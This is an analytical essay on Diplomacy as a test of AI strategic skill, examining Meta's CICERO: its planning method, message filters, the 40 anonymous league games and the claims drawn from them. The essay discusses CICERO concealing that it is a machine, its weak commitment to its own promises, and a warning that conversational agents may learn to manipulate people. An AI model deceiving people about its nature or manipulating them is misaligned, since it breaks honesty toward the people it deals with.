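# Diplomacy as a test of whether game skill carries over to strategic play against humans

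## The rules of Diplomacy and what a result in it could show

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of a map of Europe on the eve of the First World War. Before every move the players negotiate in private, and nobody enforces their promises. Then they all move at once, without dice. Researchers in artificial intelligence have used the game as a test for decades because it rewards talk, which chess, Go and poker do not. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) described CICERO, an agent that Meta had entered anonymously in an online league of human players. Since 2025 the players in these tests have mostly been large language models, the systems behind chatbots, playing against one another. How far skill in such games carries over to dealing with people depends first on the rules.

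### How a turn works

The seven powers are Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia and Turkey. Players draw them at random, and that draw is the only element of chance. The map has 75 regions, including 34 supply centres. Each centre supports one unit, either an army or a fleet. Russia starts with four centres and four units, and every other power starts with three of each. The remaining twelve centres start empty.

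Play begins in spring 1901, and each year has a spring turn and an autumn turn. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023), the sixth edition of the rulebook, allows half an hour of negotiation before the first turn and fifteen minutes before each later one. Players may talk in pairs, bluff, spread rumours or sign documents, but nothing they say or sign binds them. Each player then secretly writes one order for every unit they have, and all players reveal their orders together. A unit can hold its place, move to a neighbouring region or support another unit, and a fleet at sea can also convoy an army across the water. A player gains a centre by having a unit in it at the end of an autumn turn, and then builds or removes units until they have as many units as centres.

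All units are equally strong, and a region has room for only one. When two units try to enter the same region with equal strength, neither gets in, which players call a standoff. A lone attacker cannot push out a lone defender either. To get past an opponent, a unit needs support from a second unit, which gives up its own move to add its strength to the first. The supporting unit must be able to reach the disputed region itself, but it can belong to another player, and much of the negotiation is about getting such support. A player with three units can rarely provide enough support alone. Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, call cooperation "almost essential" to victory, although only one player can win.

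### One attack, with and without a neighbour's help

*Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal* (Niculae, Kumar and colleagues, 2015), a study of 249 online games, uses a position that shows how this works. England has an army in Belgium, a supply centre. Germany has an army next door in the Ruhr, with orders to hold, and France has one in Burgundy, which borders both. If we add a second French army in Picardy, on Belgium's other side, and have England attack the Ruhr every time, only the French player's conduct varies.

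| What France tells England | What France orders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Burgundy holds | One against one at the Ruhr. Nobody moves. |
| "I will support you into the Ruhr" | Burgundy supports Belgium to the Ruhr | Two against one. England takes the Ruhr, and the German army must retreat or disband. |
| The same promise | Burgundy holds | One against one. Nobody moves. |
| The same promise | Burgundy supports Picardy to Belgium | One against one at the Ruhr, two against one at Belgium. France takes Belgium, and the English army must retreat or disband. |

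If France promises help but merely holds, England wastes a turn. The attack on Belgium is worse, especially if England could have stopped it. Suppose England also has a fleet in the North Sea. If the English player had expected the attack, the army could have held Belgium with the fleet's support, and the French attack would have failed, two against two. But a unit can be supported in place only if it does not try to move. England sent the army towards the Ruhr because it trusted the promise, and so gave up the one defence that would have worked.

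Promised support can fail even when the player keeps the promise. If a German army in Munich attacks Burgundy, the attack cuts the French support even if it gains no ground, and England is back to one against one. England can distinguish this from a broken promise because every order becomes public after the turn, but the orders don't show why a player broke a promise. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "broken commitment" for any order that a player announces and then does not submit, whether the player planned a betrayal or changed plans late and told nobody.

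### How a game ends and how players score it

A player who controls 18 of the 34 centres wins outright, which is called a solo. The surviving players can also agree to a draw at any time. Under the 2023 rulebook, a game can also end after a set number of turns or hours, and the player with the most centres then wins. The previous edition, Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), had only the solo and the agreed draw. Draws are common because the other players tend to join forces against whoever comes close to 18. Even so, one player won outright in 39.9% of the more than 150,000 human games collected in *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019).

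Leagues and researchers often stop at a fixed date. CICERO's games ended after 1908, which allows at most sixteen rounds of movement. A game that stops there without a solo needs a way to divide the credit, and the usual one in this research is the sum-of-squares score. If Cᵢ is the number of centres that player i holds at the end, then

score of player i = Cᵢ² / (C₁² + C₂² + … + C₇²)

A solo scores 100% for the winner and nothing for anyone else. Without a solo, each player's score is the square of their centre count divided by the sum of all the players' squares. If the players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the squares add up to 238, so the leader scores 100/238, or 42.0%, with 29% of the centres. The player with two centres scores 1.7%.

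The score also depends on how the rivals' centres are divided among them. Ten centres are worth 51.0% when the other six players hold four each, but only 22.8% when one rival has 17, another has seven and the rest have none. A player who cannot gain centres can therefore still raise their score by keeping the others level, which may mean helping a weak neighbour against a strong one.

The seven scores in a game always add up to 100%, so the average is one seventh, or 14.3%. *DipLLM* (2025), a paper on training a language model to play Diplomacy, uses this equal share as its baseline because seven identical agents would average it over many games. When one player scores above 14.3%, the average of the other six falls below it. CICERO's average of 25.8% in 2022 left an average of 12.4% for its six opponents, so its lead over the people it played looks larger than its lead over an equal share.

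### Playing with talk, without it, and against copies of oneself

Players call communication "press". In a full-press game they can send private messages freely, while a no-press game, also called gunboat, allows no messages. Players can still signal through their orders in no-press games. Paquette and colleagues describe players proposing an alliance by supporting another player's unit unasked, or proposing a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, where no unit can go. Much of the research before CICERO used no-press play, which let researchers work on tactics before taking on language.

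Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, which means playing against copies of themselves. In some games there is good reason to expect this to work, because self-play can lead to an equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each player, from which nobody gains by deviating alone. Suppose an attacker can strike either of two equally valuable centres, and the defender has one unit to guard them. A defender who always guards the same centre loses the other one. If the defender instead picks at random with even odds, the attack succeeds half the time whatever the attacker does. If the attacker also picks this way, the defender cannot improve on that result, so the two strategies form an equilibrium. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, certain self-play methods converge on strategies that, like the defender's, limit a player's expected losses against any opponent.

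The guarantee no longer holds with more players. Suppose two allies can break through against Germany or Russia, but only if they attack the same one. Attacking Germany together and attacking Russia together are both equilibria. An agent that has only played with copies of itself may have settled on attacking Russia. If its ally is a person who expects them to attack Germany, both attacks fail, even though each ally's move is part of an equilibrium.

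In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) worked partly on a two-player version, France against Austria on the usual map. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues later reported that a self-play method with superhuman results in two-player versions did poorly in games with several human players, even without any messages. They attributed this to habits of play that did not fit what human allies expect. The finding is from before 2022, but the reasoning applies to newer systems too. A score in a seven-player game always depends on the population of opponents, and a strategy that does well against one population can do badly against another.

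### What a good score could mean

Press coverage of CICERO, and some of the research, moves quickly from the claim that it won to the claim that it can negotiate, and then to broader claims. There are at least four claims here, and they need different evidence.

1. **The agent scores well against a particular group of people.** Game results bear on this directly, if there are enough of them. In CICERO's case the group was 82 players in one online league of blitz games, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. Nobody had told them that this particular opponent was a machine.

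2. **It scores well by negotiating.** A final score cannot show this. An agent that finds better orders than its opponents will gain centres even if its messages do little more than avoid giving offence. To separate the two, a researcher can take the messages away and see whether the results get worse, or can ask players for their planned orders before a conversation and compare them with the orders they submit afterwards. Wongkamjan and colleagues point out that the original CICERO games left it unclear whether language or planning was responsible.

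3. **It would score well against other people and in other formats.** Five minutes is a third of what the rulebook allows for an ordinary turn, and in the online games that Niculae and colleagues studied the average season lasted nine days. That leaves time to compare one player's story with what everyone else has heard. Disclosure may matter as well. In the supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the CICERO team recall an earlier no-press experiment in which several players tried to work out which opponent was the machine so that they could attack it.

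4. **It has strategic skill outside the game.** Diplomacy has fixed rules and a board that everyone can see. The scores always add up to 100%, so no bargain can leave all seven players better off. Negotiators elsewhere can often find a deal that improves matters for everybody, and can sign a contract that a court will enforce. More games of Diplomacy will not settle whether skill survives that change; results on other tasks might. The claim turns up all the same. The builder of Every's *AI Diplomacy*, a 2025 project that set language models against one another on a public stream, presents it partly as a way to get at the question "Can I trust AI?", and most people who ask that are not thinking of a board game.

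Researchers hold three main views of what the games have shown so far. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues hold that CICERO reached human-level play in Diplomacy by cooperating and negotiating with people. Wongkamjan and colleagues, after two dozen further games between CICERO and human players, accept that it wins but attribute this mostly to its planning, and judge it less persuasive than its opponents. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, hold that games in which a language model fills every seat are useful in their own right for measuring how such models plan, negotiate and keep their word. This view does not depend on settling the disagreement over CICERO, but it needs some further reason to think that models would treat a person as they treat one another.

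## How CICERO plans its moves and writes its messages

CICERO uses separate parts to plan its moves and write its messages, which is why researchers can disagree about whether it won by talking or by planning. A planning module works out what each player is likely to order and what CICERO should order. A language model then writes messages that fit the plan. Newer projects tend not to divide the work this way. Duffy and colleagues' software shows the game to an ordinary language model and collects its messages and orders. They note that CICERO needed specialised components and extensive training on human games.

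### One turn, step by step

1. A model that has learned from human games looks at the board, the recent orders and CICERO's own conversations, and predicts what all seven players will order. Conversations between other players are private, so they play no part in the prediction.
2. The planning module narrows the options to 35 sets of orders per player. It then revises the predictions, giving more weight to orders that would serve the player well.
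3. It picks the orders for CICERO that do best against the revised predictions.
4. Those orders, together with orders that CICERO would like the other player to give, form the "intent" of a message. A dialogue model with 2.7 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, writes candidate messages to match.
5. Filters throw out candidates that make no sense, contradict the plan or give too much away.
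6. CICERO sends a message that survives. It plans again whenever it sends or receives one, and at the end of the turn it submits the orders from its latest plan.

In the 2022 games, all of this had to fit into five minutes of negotiation, and CICERO could answer most messages within 15 to 30 seconds. To make this possible, the team gave each of the six conversations its own machine and used another to update the orders. If Germany sent a new message, CICERO restarted its reply to Germany but not a message to Italy that was already under way. It therefore sometimes wrote to one player using slightly outdated information about another.

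Another model determined whether CICERO wrote to a player at all. It was trained on the habits of ordinary players, which would have made CICERO send too few messages. The top 5% of players in the training data sent almost 2.5 times as many messages per turn as the average. The team therefore added a rule that CICERO would try to write to everyone at the start of each turn in the first two years. Under a second rule, after that it also tried to write to any player with whom its first plan for the turn involved support, a convoy or a joint attack.

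### Why copying people is not enough

The simplest way to predict orders from a conversation is to train a model to imitate past games, but a false message can mislead such a model. The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* gives an example. England has made a common opening, and the imitation model assigns a probability of about 94% to the natural next step, a convoy that takes an army to Norway. Russia, which would much prefer that the army go to Belgium, then writes, "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!" England never agreed to this, but the model now assigns a probability of 85% to the convoy to Belgium.

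The team explains that people rarely thank each other for an agreement they haven't made. Thanks and the agreed move therefore appear together in the training data, and a model that learns only correlations can't tell that the agreement caused both. If an agent acted on these predictions, its opponents could choose its orders. In a similar example from Meta's announcement of CICERO (2022), a player says they are glad the agent has agreed to leave Paris, and the agent may then leave even if that is a clear blunder.

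CICERO still needs the imitation model, because people follow conventions that calculation alone would not reveal. The planning method, piKL, starts from the model's prediction, called the anchor policy, and corrects it according to what each player stands to gain. A policy here is a list of probabilities, one for each set of orders a player might submit.

piKL assumes that each player wants a high expected score but pays a penalty for departing from the anchor policy. The penalty is λ (lambda) times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. If τ(a) is the anchor's probability for a set of orders a, and Q(a) is the expected final score from playing it, the best policy under that penalty is

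π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". We calculate the right-hand side for every option, then divide each result by their total so that the probabilities add up to one.

In the earlier position, France has promised to support England's move into the Ruhr but could seize Belgium instead. Suppose the imitation model gives a 90% probability to France keeping the promise and 10% to the attack. If France can expect a final score of 15% by keeping the promise and 18% by attacking, the attack is worth 3 percentage points more.

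| λ | Factor by which the odds of an attack rise, exp(0.03/λ) | France keeps the promise | France takes Belgium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 | 89.1% | 10.9% |
| 0.03 | 2.7 | 76.8% | 23.2% |
| 0.003 | 22,026 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

As λ decreases, the prediction shifts from what people usually do after such a conversation toward the moves that are best for France.

In a real turn, France's gains depend on what England does, and England's depend on what France does. piKL therefore revises both players' policies over many rounds, 256 in CICERO's case, and averages the results. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method and reported tests in no-press games. With λ at 0.1, piKL predicted human moves about as well as pure imitation did and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitation agents. With λ at 0.001, it scored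 higher and predicted human moves better than the same kind of search without any penalty. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reported a later test against humans, a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Two agents based on piKL had the highest average scores among players with more than two games.

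Those agents also dropped the assumption that the same λ applies to every player. CICERO drops it too, and in each round draws λ from six values that lie between 0.001 and 0.3 before some adjustment for the position. We can think of each value as a type of player, from the conventional to the ruthless. If France were equally likely to be any of the three types in the table, the predicted chance of an attack would be 44.7%.

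### What a false thank-you can still do

CICERO chooses its own orders by maximizing Q(a) + λ log τ(a) with a low λ of 0.003, so the conversation has only a small effect on its choice. Suppose that after Russia's message the imitation model gives 85% to Belgium and 15% to Norway. This gives Belgium an advantage of 0.003 × log(85/15), or about 0.005. If Norway's expected score is more than about half a percentage point higher than Belgium's, CICERO still moves to Norway.

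The team write that planning "eliminates this weakness", which is a slight overstatement. A false thank-you can still change which move CICERO chooses when two are nearly equal in value, and planning doesn't help if the value estimates are wrong. CICERO's own promises also enter the calculation through τ, with the same small weight. If the model gives 90% probability to the orders CICERO has promised and 10% to an alternative, CICERO favours the alternative once it is worth 0.7 percentage points more. This step therefore does little to make CICERO keep its promises, though whether it was honest in practice is disputed.

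Sincere offers can still change CICERO's plans. In one test position CICERO, as France, is fighting England and proposes that they stop. If England agrees, CICERO puts the chance of an English retreat at 85% and pulls back its own fleet as promised. If England replies that it cannot trust France, CICERO expects an attack and keeps its armies on the coast. In a third version, England agrees on condition that France also vacates Kiel and Holland. CICERO withdraws the fleet but leaves the armies where they are, because moving them would leave it too exposed. CICERO judges a message by estimating what people usually do after sending one like it and whether the sender would gain by doing something else. It has no separate lie detector.

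### Planning with one player at a time

piKL can handle all seven players at once, and in no-press games it did. Private conversation makes that a bad model of the game, for two reasons.

Players negotiate in private, so CICERO runs a separate calculation with each of the other six players, using only its conversation with that player. A faster model, which ignores messages, fills in the orders of the remaining five. If CICERO, as Italy, discussed a move to Venice with Austria, a joint calculation for all the players would predict France's orders as if France knew about the plan.

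The other difficulty is that opponents make deals CICERO can't see. For example, Germany may have agreed to support a French army into either the Ruhr or Munich. Even without access to the deal, CICERO's predictions should have the two players' orders match. Predicting each of the six opponents separately loses that connection. If each player has a 50% chance of choosing each destination, the orders in independent predictions won't match half the time.

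To restore the connection, CICERO samples 1,000 combinations of the other players' orders and weights each one by its probability in a model of joint play, divided by its probability if everyone acted independently. Suppose the joint model gives 45% to each of the two combinations in which France and Germany's orders match and 5% to each of the two in which they don't. If France and Germany acted independently, each of the four would have a probability of 25%, so the matches get a weight of 1.8 and the mismatches 0.2. CICERO now expects the two to coordinate 90% of the time, even though it hasn't seen their messages to each other.

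### A value model that never saw a message

The expected scores in these calculations come from a value model, which estimates each player's final score from a given position. Human games alone were poor training data for it, because the team had only about 100,000 final results and a game's result is weak evidence about any one position along the way. The team instead used self-play with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, and added a penalty for drifting away from human play.

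Those training games included no conversation, because simulating it would have taken too much computation. The team kept the agent's play close to a model of the orders that all seven human players gave together. People who have made a deal tend to give orders that fit together, so the model captures this coordination without modeling their messages.

The value model takes in the board and the recent orders, so it gives two positions the same value if these match, even if the players are close allies in one and have just caught each other lying in the other. The orders show an attack on a neighbour but not the promise it broke. CICERO therefore had no way to calculate that a lie this year might lose it an ally three years later. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* acknowledges that CICERO reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn's orders, and did not model how dialogue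 affects relationships over a game.

This is hard to reconcile with Meta's claim, in its announcement, that CICERO can work out that it will need a particular player later and devise a strategy to win that person's favour. Its messages could talk about the future, since they imitated people who do, but the planner did not calculate what goodwill was worth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) lists natural-language negotiation among the things that reinforcement learning can master. CICERO is weak support for that, because its reinforcement learning involved no language.

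### How the team tied messages to plans

The dialogue model started as a language model trained on general internet text, and the team trained it further on messages from human games. That alone would have taught it to imitate human messages regardless of the moves the planner chose. To let the planner control what the messages said, the team labelled every training message with an intent, meaning the orders that the sender and recipient would most likely give, in this turn and the next few, if the conversation stopped there.

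Nobody had recorded what the players intended, so the team had to infer it. The orders that the two players later submitted are an unreliable guide, because a player may have lied or changed their mind. Suppose the player controlling France promises support into the Ruhr and then takes Belgium. Labeling the promise with the attack on Belgium would teach the model to write friendly offers when it plans to attack.

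The team instead trained a model to predict orders from conversations, leaving out turns in which a player had probably lied. To find those turns, they estimated how likely the next turn was to open with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn", and dropped the 5% of turns with the highest scores. The model then labelled all the messages, including lies. For each message, its input was the conversation up to that point, followed by invented lines in which both players confirmed that they had entered their orders. It therefore labelled a false promise of support as "support", matching what the message said.

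On 194 messages that the team labelled by hand, the inferred intents contained the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler version. Leaving out the probable lies accounted for the last four percentage points, or about eight messages, so the evidence for that step is weak.

During a game, the planner supplies the intent, which consists of the orders CICERO currently plans to submit and a set of orders for the message's recipient. To choose the recipient's orders, the planner considers those that the recipient might plausibly give and that a person might plausibly suggest, then picks the set that is best for CICERO. When the plan was for England to take Belgium with French help, the model generated this message to France: "Mind supporting Edi - Bel?" It generated an offer of support instead when the plan was to help France take Belgium.

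Two expert players from the team rated messages in 126 situations without knowing which version of the model had written them. When the model was given the board but no intents, 83% of its messages were consistent with the plan. Adding intents raised that to 93%, and raised the share that the experts rated notably better than an average player's from 29% to 37%. The experts had picked the situations for being interesting, so the figures may not hold for routine messages.

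Because CICERO's messages are tied to its real plans, they can reveal an attack to the player it plans to attack. The team accepted this risk because tying messages to plans made CICERO more honest and better at coordinating, and they relied on the filters to catch messages that gave away too much.

### What the filters removed

The largest filter was a set of 16 classifiers for detecting nonsense. The team trained them to tell real messages from corrupted ones, which it made by swapping place names, deleting parts of the conversation, or blanking out half the words and having a weaker model fill the gaps. Some specialised in detecting wrong numbers or misplaced negatives. If any one of the 16 gave a message a high enough nonsense score, CICERO dropped it.

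In live games this filtering removed about 53% of the messages that reached it, though far fewer were actually nonsense. Experts had marked 24% of the messages used to set the thresholds as nonsense. The classifiers flagged 63% of that same set, including nine-tenths of the nonsense, which implies that about two in three flagged messages were fine. The team could accept these false alarms because the model could write another message, whereas one absurd message might lose CICERO an ally.

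Another filter checked whether messages fit the plan. It compared how likely CICERO's intended orders were with and without the message in the conversation, and dropped the message if it made them noticeably less likely. In a test set with only 20 contradictions, the filter caught 65% of them but also removed 24% of the other messages. In live games it removed about 19% of messages.

To filter out messages that gave too much away, CICERO drafted eight messages and used piKL to predict how the recipient would respond to each and how that would affect CICERO's expected score. If the drafts differed enough, which the team expected in about 15% of cases, CICERO discarded the worst three and picked one of the others at random. When experts compared kept and discarded messages and had a preference, they chose the kept one 62% of the time, somewhat better than chance.

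Simpler rules blocked insults, repetition and topics on which CICERO could only make things up, such as time zones and previous games. Some mistakes still got through. In a test game, CICERO, playing Austria, asked Italy to move an army to Venice, then later told Italy that it was not a fan of the move. The Italian player, a member of the team, pointed out that CICERO had suggested it. The team suspect that errors like this did not reveal CICERO as an AI in the league because people under time pressure make them too.

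## The forty anonymous games and the case for human-level play

Between 19 August and 13 October 2022, Meta's team entered CICERO in 40 games of a blitz league on the Diplomacy site webDiplomacy.net. CICERO played against six people in each game and 82 different people across the 40 games. Players had five minutes to negotiate each turn, and play stopped after the game year 1908 so that a game fitted into two hours. CICERO sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play, or about 130 a game, and its sum-of-squares score averaged 25.8%.

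The claim in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* depends on these games. On its results page, Meta describes building trust, negotiating and cooperating as "the only way to win". If that is right, an agent that outscores most of the people it plays must be good at all three. The argument is reasonable because a player can do little without support from others. Even an agent with excellent tactics would be an easy target if nobody wanted to work with it. CICERO had to avoid becoming one in game after game, among people who had no obligation to help it.

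### What the players knew

Players could not see one another's usernames during a game, and nobody told them that one of their opponents was a machine. webDiplomacy has a general notice that the site takes part in AI research and that some game modes let people play against AI agents. *FAIR made an agent capable of playing Diplomacy well at blitz speed* (2022), a reaction from the day of publication, describes this as a warning in the terms of service that players might meet an automated agent. That sounds more specific than the team's own description of the notice. Someone who had read the notice could still have expected six human opponents in a league game.

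The supplement to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* gives two reasons for not telling players that they were facing an AI. The team wanted to see whether CICERO could pass as a person, which only works if people don't know. They also thought that telling players would spoil the measurement. People talk to machines differently than they talk to each other, and in a study comparing humans with an AI, the team expected players to look for the agent and then favour it or shun it. Its score would then partly reflect what people think of machines. Some players in the team's earlier no-press games had tried to single out the agent, though they often couldn't tell which opponent to attack.

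After the last game, the team told everyone who had played with CICERO that they had played with an AI, gave them a way to contact the researchers, and asked for consent to publish their conversations. This consent covered only publication, so nobody had a chance to decline to take part. The stakes in a two-hour board game are small, but the team warn in the supplement that conversational agents may learn to manipulate people. They cite, among existing safeguards, a law that requires bots to identify themselves in commerce and politics.

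The paper's two showcase conversations come from test games in which the other player was one of its authors, not from the league. In one, CICERO persuades Italy to join a campaign against Turkey. In the other, it gets a reluctant Turkey to give up a centre by pointing out better targets. These conversations show what CICERO could do at its best with a cooperative expert, so they are weaker evidence of how it talked to strangers.

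### Where CICERO finished

The supplement lists every player's average score and number of games with CICERO. By average score, CICERO came 10th of 83. Six of the nine people above it had played only once, and one good game is enough to top such a list. The paper's headline claim is therefore limited to participants who played more than one game, among whom CICERO ranked in the top 10%.

Of the 83 players, 46 played more than one game, and three of those had a higher average than CICERO, which placed it 4th of 46. The same count with other cut-offs for games played gives the following results.

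| Players included | Number, with CICERO | CICERO's rank | Rank as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 83 | 10th | 12.0% |
| At least two games | 46 | 4th | 8.7% |
| At least three games | 34 | 3rd | 8.8% |
| At least four games | 24 | 3rd | 12.5% |
| At least five games | 19 | 2nd | 10.5% |

The claim is true only with the condition the team attached to it. Marginal Revolution's *AI Conquers Diplomacy* (2022) and *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)* (2022) both omit the condition and put CICERO in the top 10% of players, which is wrong, though only by two percentage points. The Conversation's *An AI named Cicero can beat humans in Diplomacy* (2022) reversed the figure, reporting that about 10% of the humans CICERO played had beaten it. The list can't confirm this because it contains averages, which show which people did better over their own games but not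 who finished ahead of CICERO in a game they shared.

Only one person who played five or more games did better than CICERO. This player averaged about 35% over 11 games with CICERO, nine points more than the agent averaged over its 40. "Human-level" is a reasonable name for this result, which is fairly modest by the standards of game-playing AI. The Conversation made the same point by comparing it to Go, where the best programs were already far better than every human.

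The league also included an eight-game tournament with 21 participants, which CICERO won. Each participant could play up to six games, and their best three counted. Screenshot's *Meta's new AI can deceive and beat humans* (2022) merged this with the league table and wrongly reported second place in a five-game tournament. I would give the win little weight, because this scoring favours those who play more games and can drop their bad ones, and only six of the 21 played five or more.

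### What "more than double" adds

Nearly every account of CICERO repeats that it scored more than double the human average. Once we know the 25.8%, this tells us nothing new, because the human average follows from it:

(100 − 25.8) / 6 = 12.4

CICERO's average is 2.1 times that figure but only 1.8 times the equal share of 14.3%.

If s is the agent's average score, it is more than double its opponents' average whenever

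s > 2 × (100 − s) / 6

which works out to s > 25. "More than double the human average" is therefore another way of saying "above 25%", and CICERO cleared that line by less than one percentage point. Over 40 games the margin comes to about 33 points in total. If a single game had ended at 15% instead of 50%, the phrase would have been false, and chance can easily move a 40-game average by more than that.

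The human average includes 14 people, out of 82, who averaged zero, 13 of them in their only game with CICERO. A player scores zero after losing every centre or when somebody else wins outright. CICERO might therefore have built its lead on people who played with it once and played badly.

The list allows a rough check. Eighteen people played at least five games with CICERO, filling 129 of the 240 human seats. Weighted by games, their scores averaged 14.4%, while the other 64 people averaged 10.0%. The regulars were stronger, but CICERO's average was still 1.8 times theirs. They played in the same league and could take centres from the same weak opponents, so weak opponents do not explain why CICERO scored so much higher than they did. This comparison supports Meta's case better than the "more than double" claim does.

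### Passing as a person

The blind design supports the conclusion that strangers treated CICERO as a possible ally throughout whole games. A final score alone could not show this. In the 17 games for which the supplement has message counts, CICERO received about as many messages as it sent.

In *On the Diplomacy AI* (2022), Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who has played Diplomacy online, explains why this matters. He finds that people write at length to players they want as allies and curtly to players they are about to attack. A player whom everyone had dismissed would hear very little. CICERO's opponents thought they were writing to a person, so they weren't writing out of curiosity about a machine.

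To help CICERO make a good first impression, the team gave its dialogue model two sample messages by expert players before it wrote its opening message of a game. The model tended to match their style. In a blind comparison of 121 pairs of messages, people preferred the ones written with these samples 73% of the time. CICERO also wrote its longest messages in the first two years, when players are choosing their allies. Mowshowitz thinks much of its advantage came from this kind of attention. CICERO could give all six other players a detailed answer, whereas a person with five minutes to negotiate has to neglect somebody.

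Meta's announcement went further and claimed that people often preferred working with CICERO to working with other humans. The Decoder reported the claim as Meta's own. There is good evidence that people were willing to work with CICERO, but not that they preferred it. The closest evidence in the supplement points the other way, since CICERO took part in fewer coordinated supports per game than the human players did.

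Accounts also differ on whether any player suspected that CICERO was an AI. *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)* says that the other players in every game were convinced it was human. Gary Marcus, a scientist and entrepreneur, and Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, wrote in *Communications of the ACM* (2022) that only one player suspected a bot. According to *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, no message during a game indicated that a player believed they were facing an AI. One player mentioned in a chat after a game that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot, but the suspicion did not spread.

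These accounts are consistent if we consider only what people wrote. One person voiced a suspicion, after play had ended. We don't know how many players had suspicions, because the team do not report asking them before telling them the truth. The lack of accusations during play is some evidence that players did not spot the machine, since anyone who had could have used the discovery to turn the others against it. But a player with five minutes and a front to defend may notice an odd message and move on without mentioning it, so the evidence is too weak to say that players were "convinced".

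### A habit that pays while nobody knows

The best-known praise for CICERO came from Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion at Diplomacy. *Human-level Full-Press Diplomacy (some bare facts)* quotes him calling it ruthless and patient, with a conversational style that was direct but had some empathy. Goff is also one of the paper's authors, so this is not an outside assessment.

Still, he made a point worth taking seriously when he told Meta that many human players start "getting motivated by revenge and CICERO never does that". Screenshot presented this as a strength, and in the league it probably was. CICERO looked for the best move still available, while a player who spends three years punishing a traitor usually ruins both positions.

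Mowshowitz also noticed the habit that Goff admired, but saw a weakness in it. People avoid attacking an ally in Diplomacy partly because they fear the ally will spend the rest of the game trying to make them lose. CICERO's opponents thought it was a person, so they had the usual reason to hold back, but CICERO avoided the sacrifices that carrying out such threats usually requires. If they had known that it would let most attacks go, they could have attacked whenever the board allowed.

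Mowshowitz's one example was a recorded game in which a human expert knowingly played Russia against six copies of CICERO. The expert made two early mistakes and nearly lost his position. He recovered with some luck and, from 1904 on, by asking himself what a bot would do. Marginal Revolution, on what appears to be the same recording, emphasized instead that the expert hardly mentioned the AI and treated the game as one against six very good players. Both impressions can be accurate, but one game between six copies of CICERO and one human can't settle how CICERO would do against six people who knew it was a machine.

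Mowshowitz is less convincing when he calls CICERO's tactics mediocre and its strategy worse. Wongkamjan and colleagues, who studied CICERO's play far more closely in 2024, concluded that its strategic abilities exceed those of human players. Their finding doesn't undermine Mowshowitz's point about revenge, which doesn't depend on how well CICERO moves its units. That point also fits CICERO's design, because its planner had no way to calculate what a reputation for retaliating would be worth in later years.

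### What the league did not test

The team kept CICERO's identity secret, which made its score easier to interpret, but the 40 games therefore provide no evidence of how people treat CICERO when they know it is software. Most agents that negotiate for someone in ordinary life would have to deal with people who know, or could find out, that they are talking to software.

The games also left out long negotiation. Marcus and Davis thought that five-minute turns favour computers and that humans might still dominate the slower game. Mowshowitz agreed, arguing that five minutes is a very long time for a machine, and did not expect CICERO to do well at a world championship with full-length turns. CICERO had less time to spare than that suggests, since the team had to work hard to make it keep up. More time would have helped CICERO too, but it would probably have helped people more, because they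 could have compared its promises with what it told their neighbours and gone back over its contradictions. The team also expected longer formats to be harder but, like the others, offered no test of their prediction.

A subtler gap is that players couldn't recognise CICERO from earlier games, because usernames were hidden. Forty-five of the 82 played it at least twice, and two played it 11 times, but a player it had betrayed in one game couldn't hold that against it in a later one. In a club or on a tournament circuit, players remember who betrayed them. *Meta AI announces Cicero* (2022) points out that expert players who advise against lying do so partly because reputations carry over between games, whereas CICERO had no reputation to protect in this league.

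The most important omission for the dispute over CICERO is a comparison without messages. Suppose the team had entered the same planner in another 40 league games and let it send nothing, or only pleasantries. If it had still averaged about 25%, the conversation would have contributed little to the score. If it had fallen to 14%, Meta's case would be much stronger. The team did run versions of CICERO without dialogue, but only in simulated games against other agents. They explain in the supplement that many more tests with people would have been impractical. That is a good reason, since six opponents playing for 72 hours comes to more than 430 hours of people's time, and each further version would have needed about as much again. But without the comparison, CICERO's wins leave open whether it negotiated well.

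### Early views on wider use

The result surprised many people at the time, including some who had worked on it. Noam Brown, one of the lead authors, had expected success to take a decade when he started in 2019, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called human-level play in Diplomacy "a true breakthrough for cooperative AI" on Meta's project page. In its announcement, Meta acknowledged that CICERO could only play Diplomacy, but suggested that its technology might lead to assistants that teach people a new skill over a long conversation, or to video game characters that understand what a player wants.

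Marcus and Davis, writing three days after publication, called the results "genuinely impressive" but doubted that much of this would follow, because of how the team had built CICERO. AlphaZero, which learned Go entirely by playing against itself, could learn to play on a larger board with little extra human work. CICERO, however, had learned from about 125,000 human games on one map. If someone changed the map or let units travel by air, they argued, people would have to play a comparable number of games under the new rules before anyone could retrain it. They thought the general style of work might be useful for tasks such as negotiating a team's work schedule or planning a wedding, but that little of the specific architecture would carry over.

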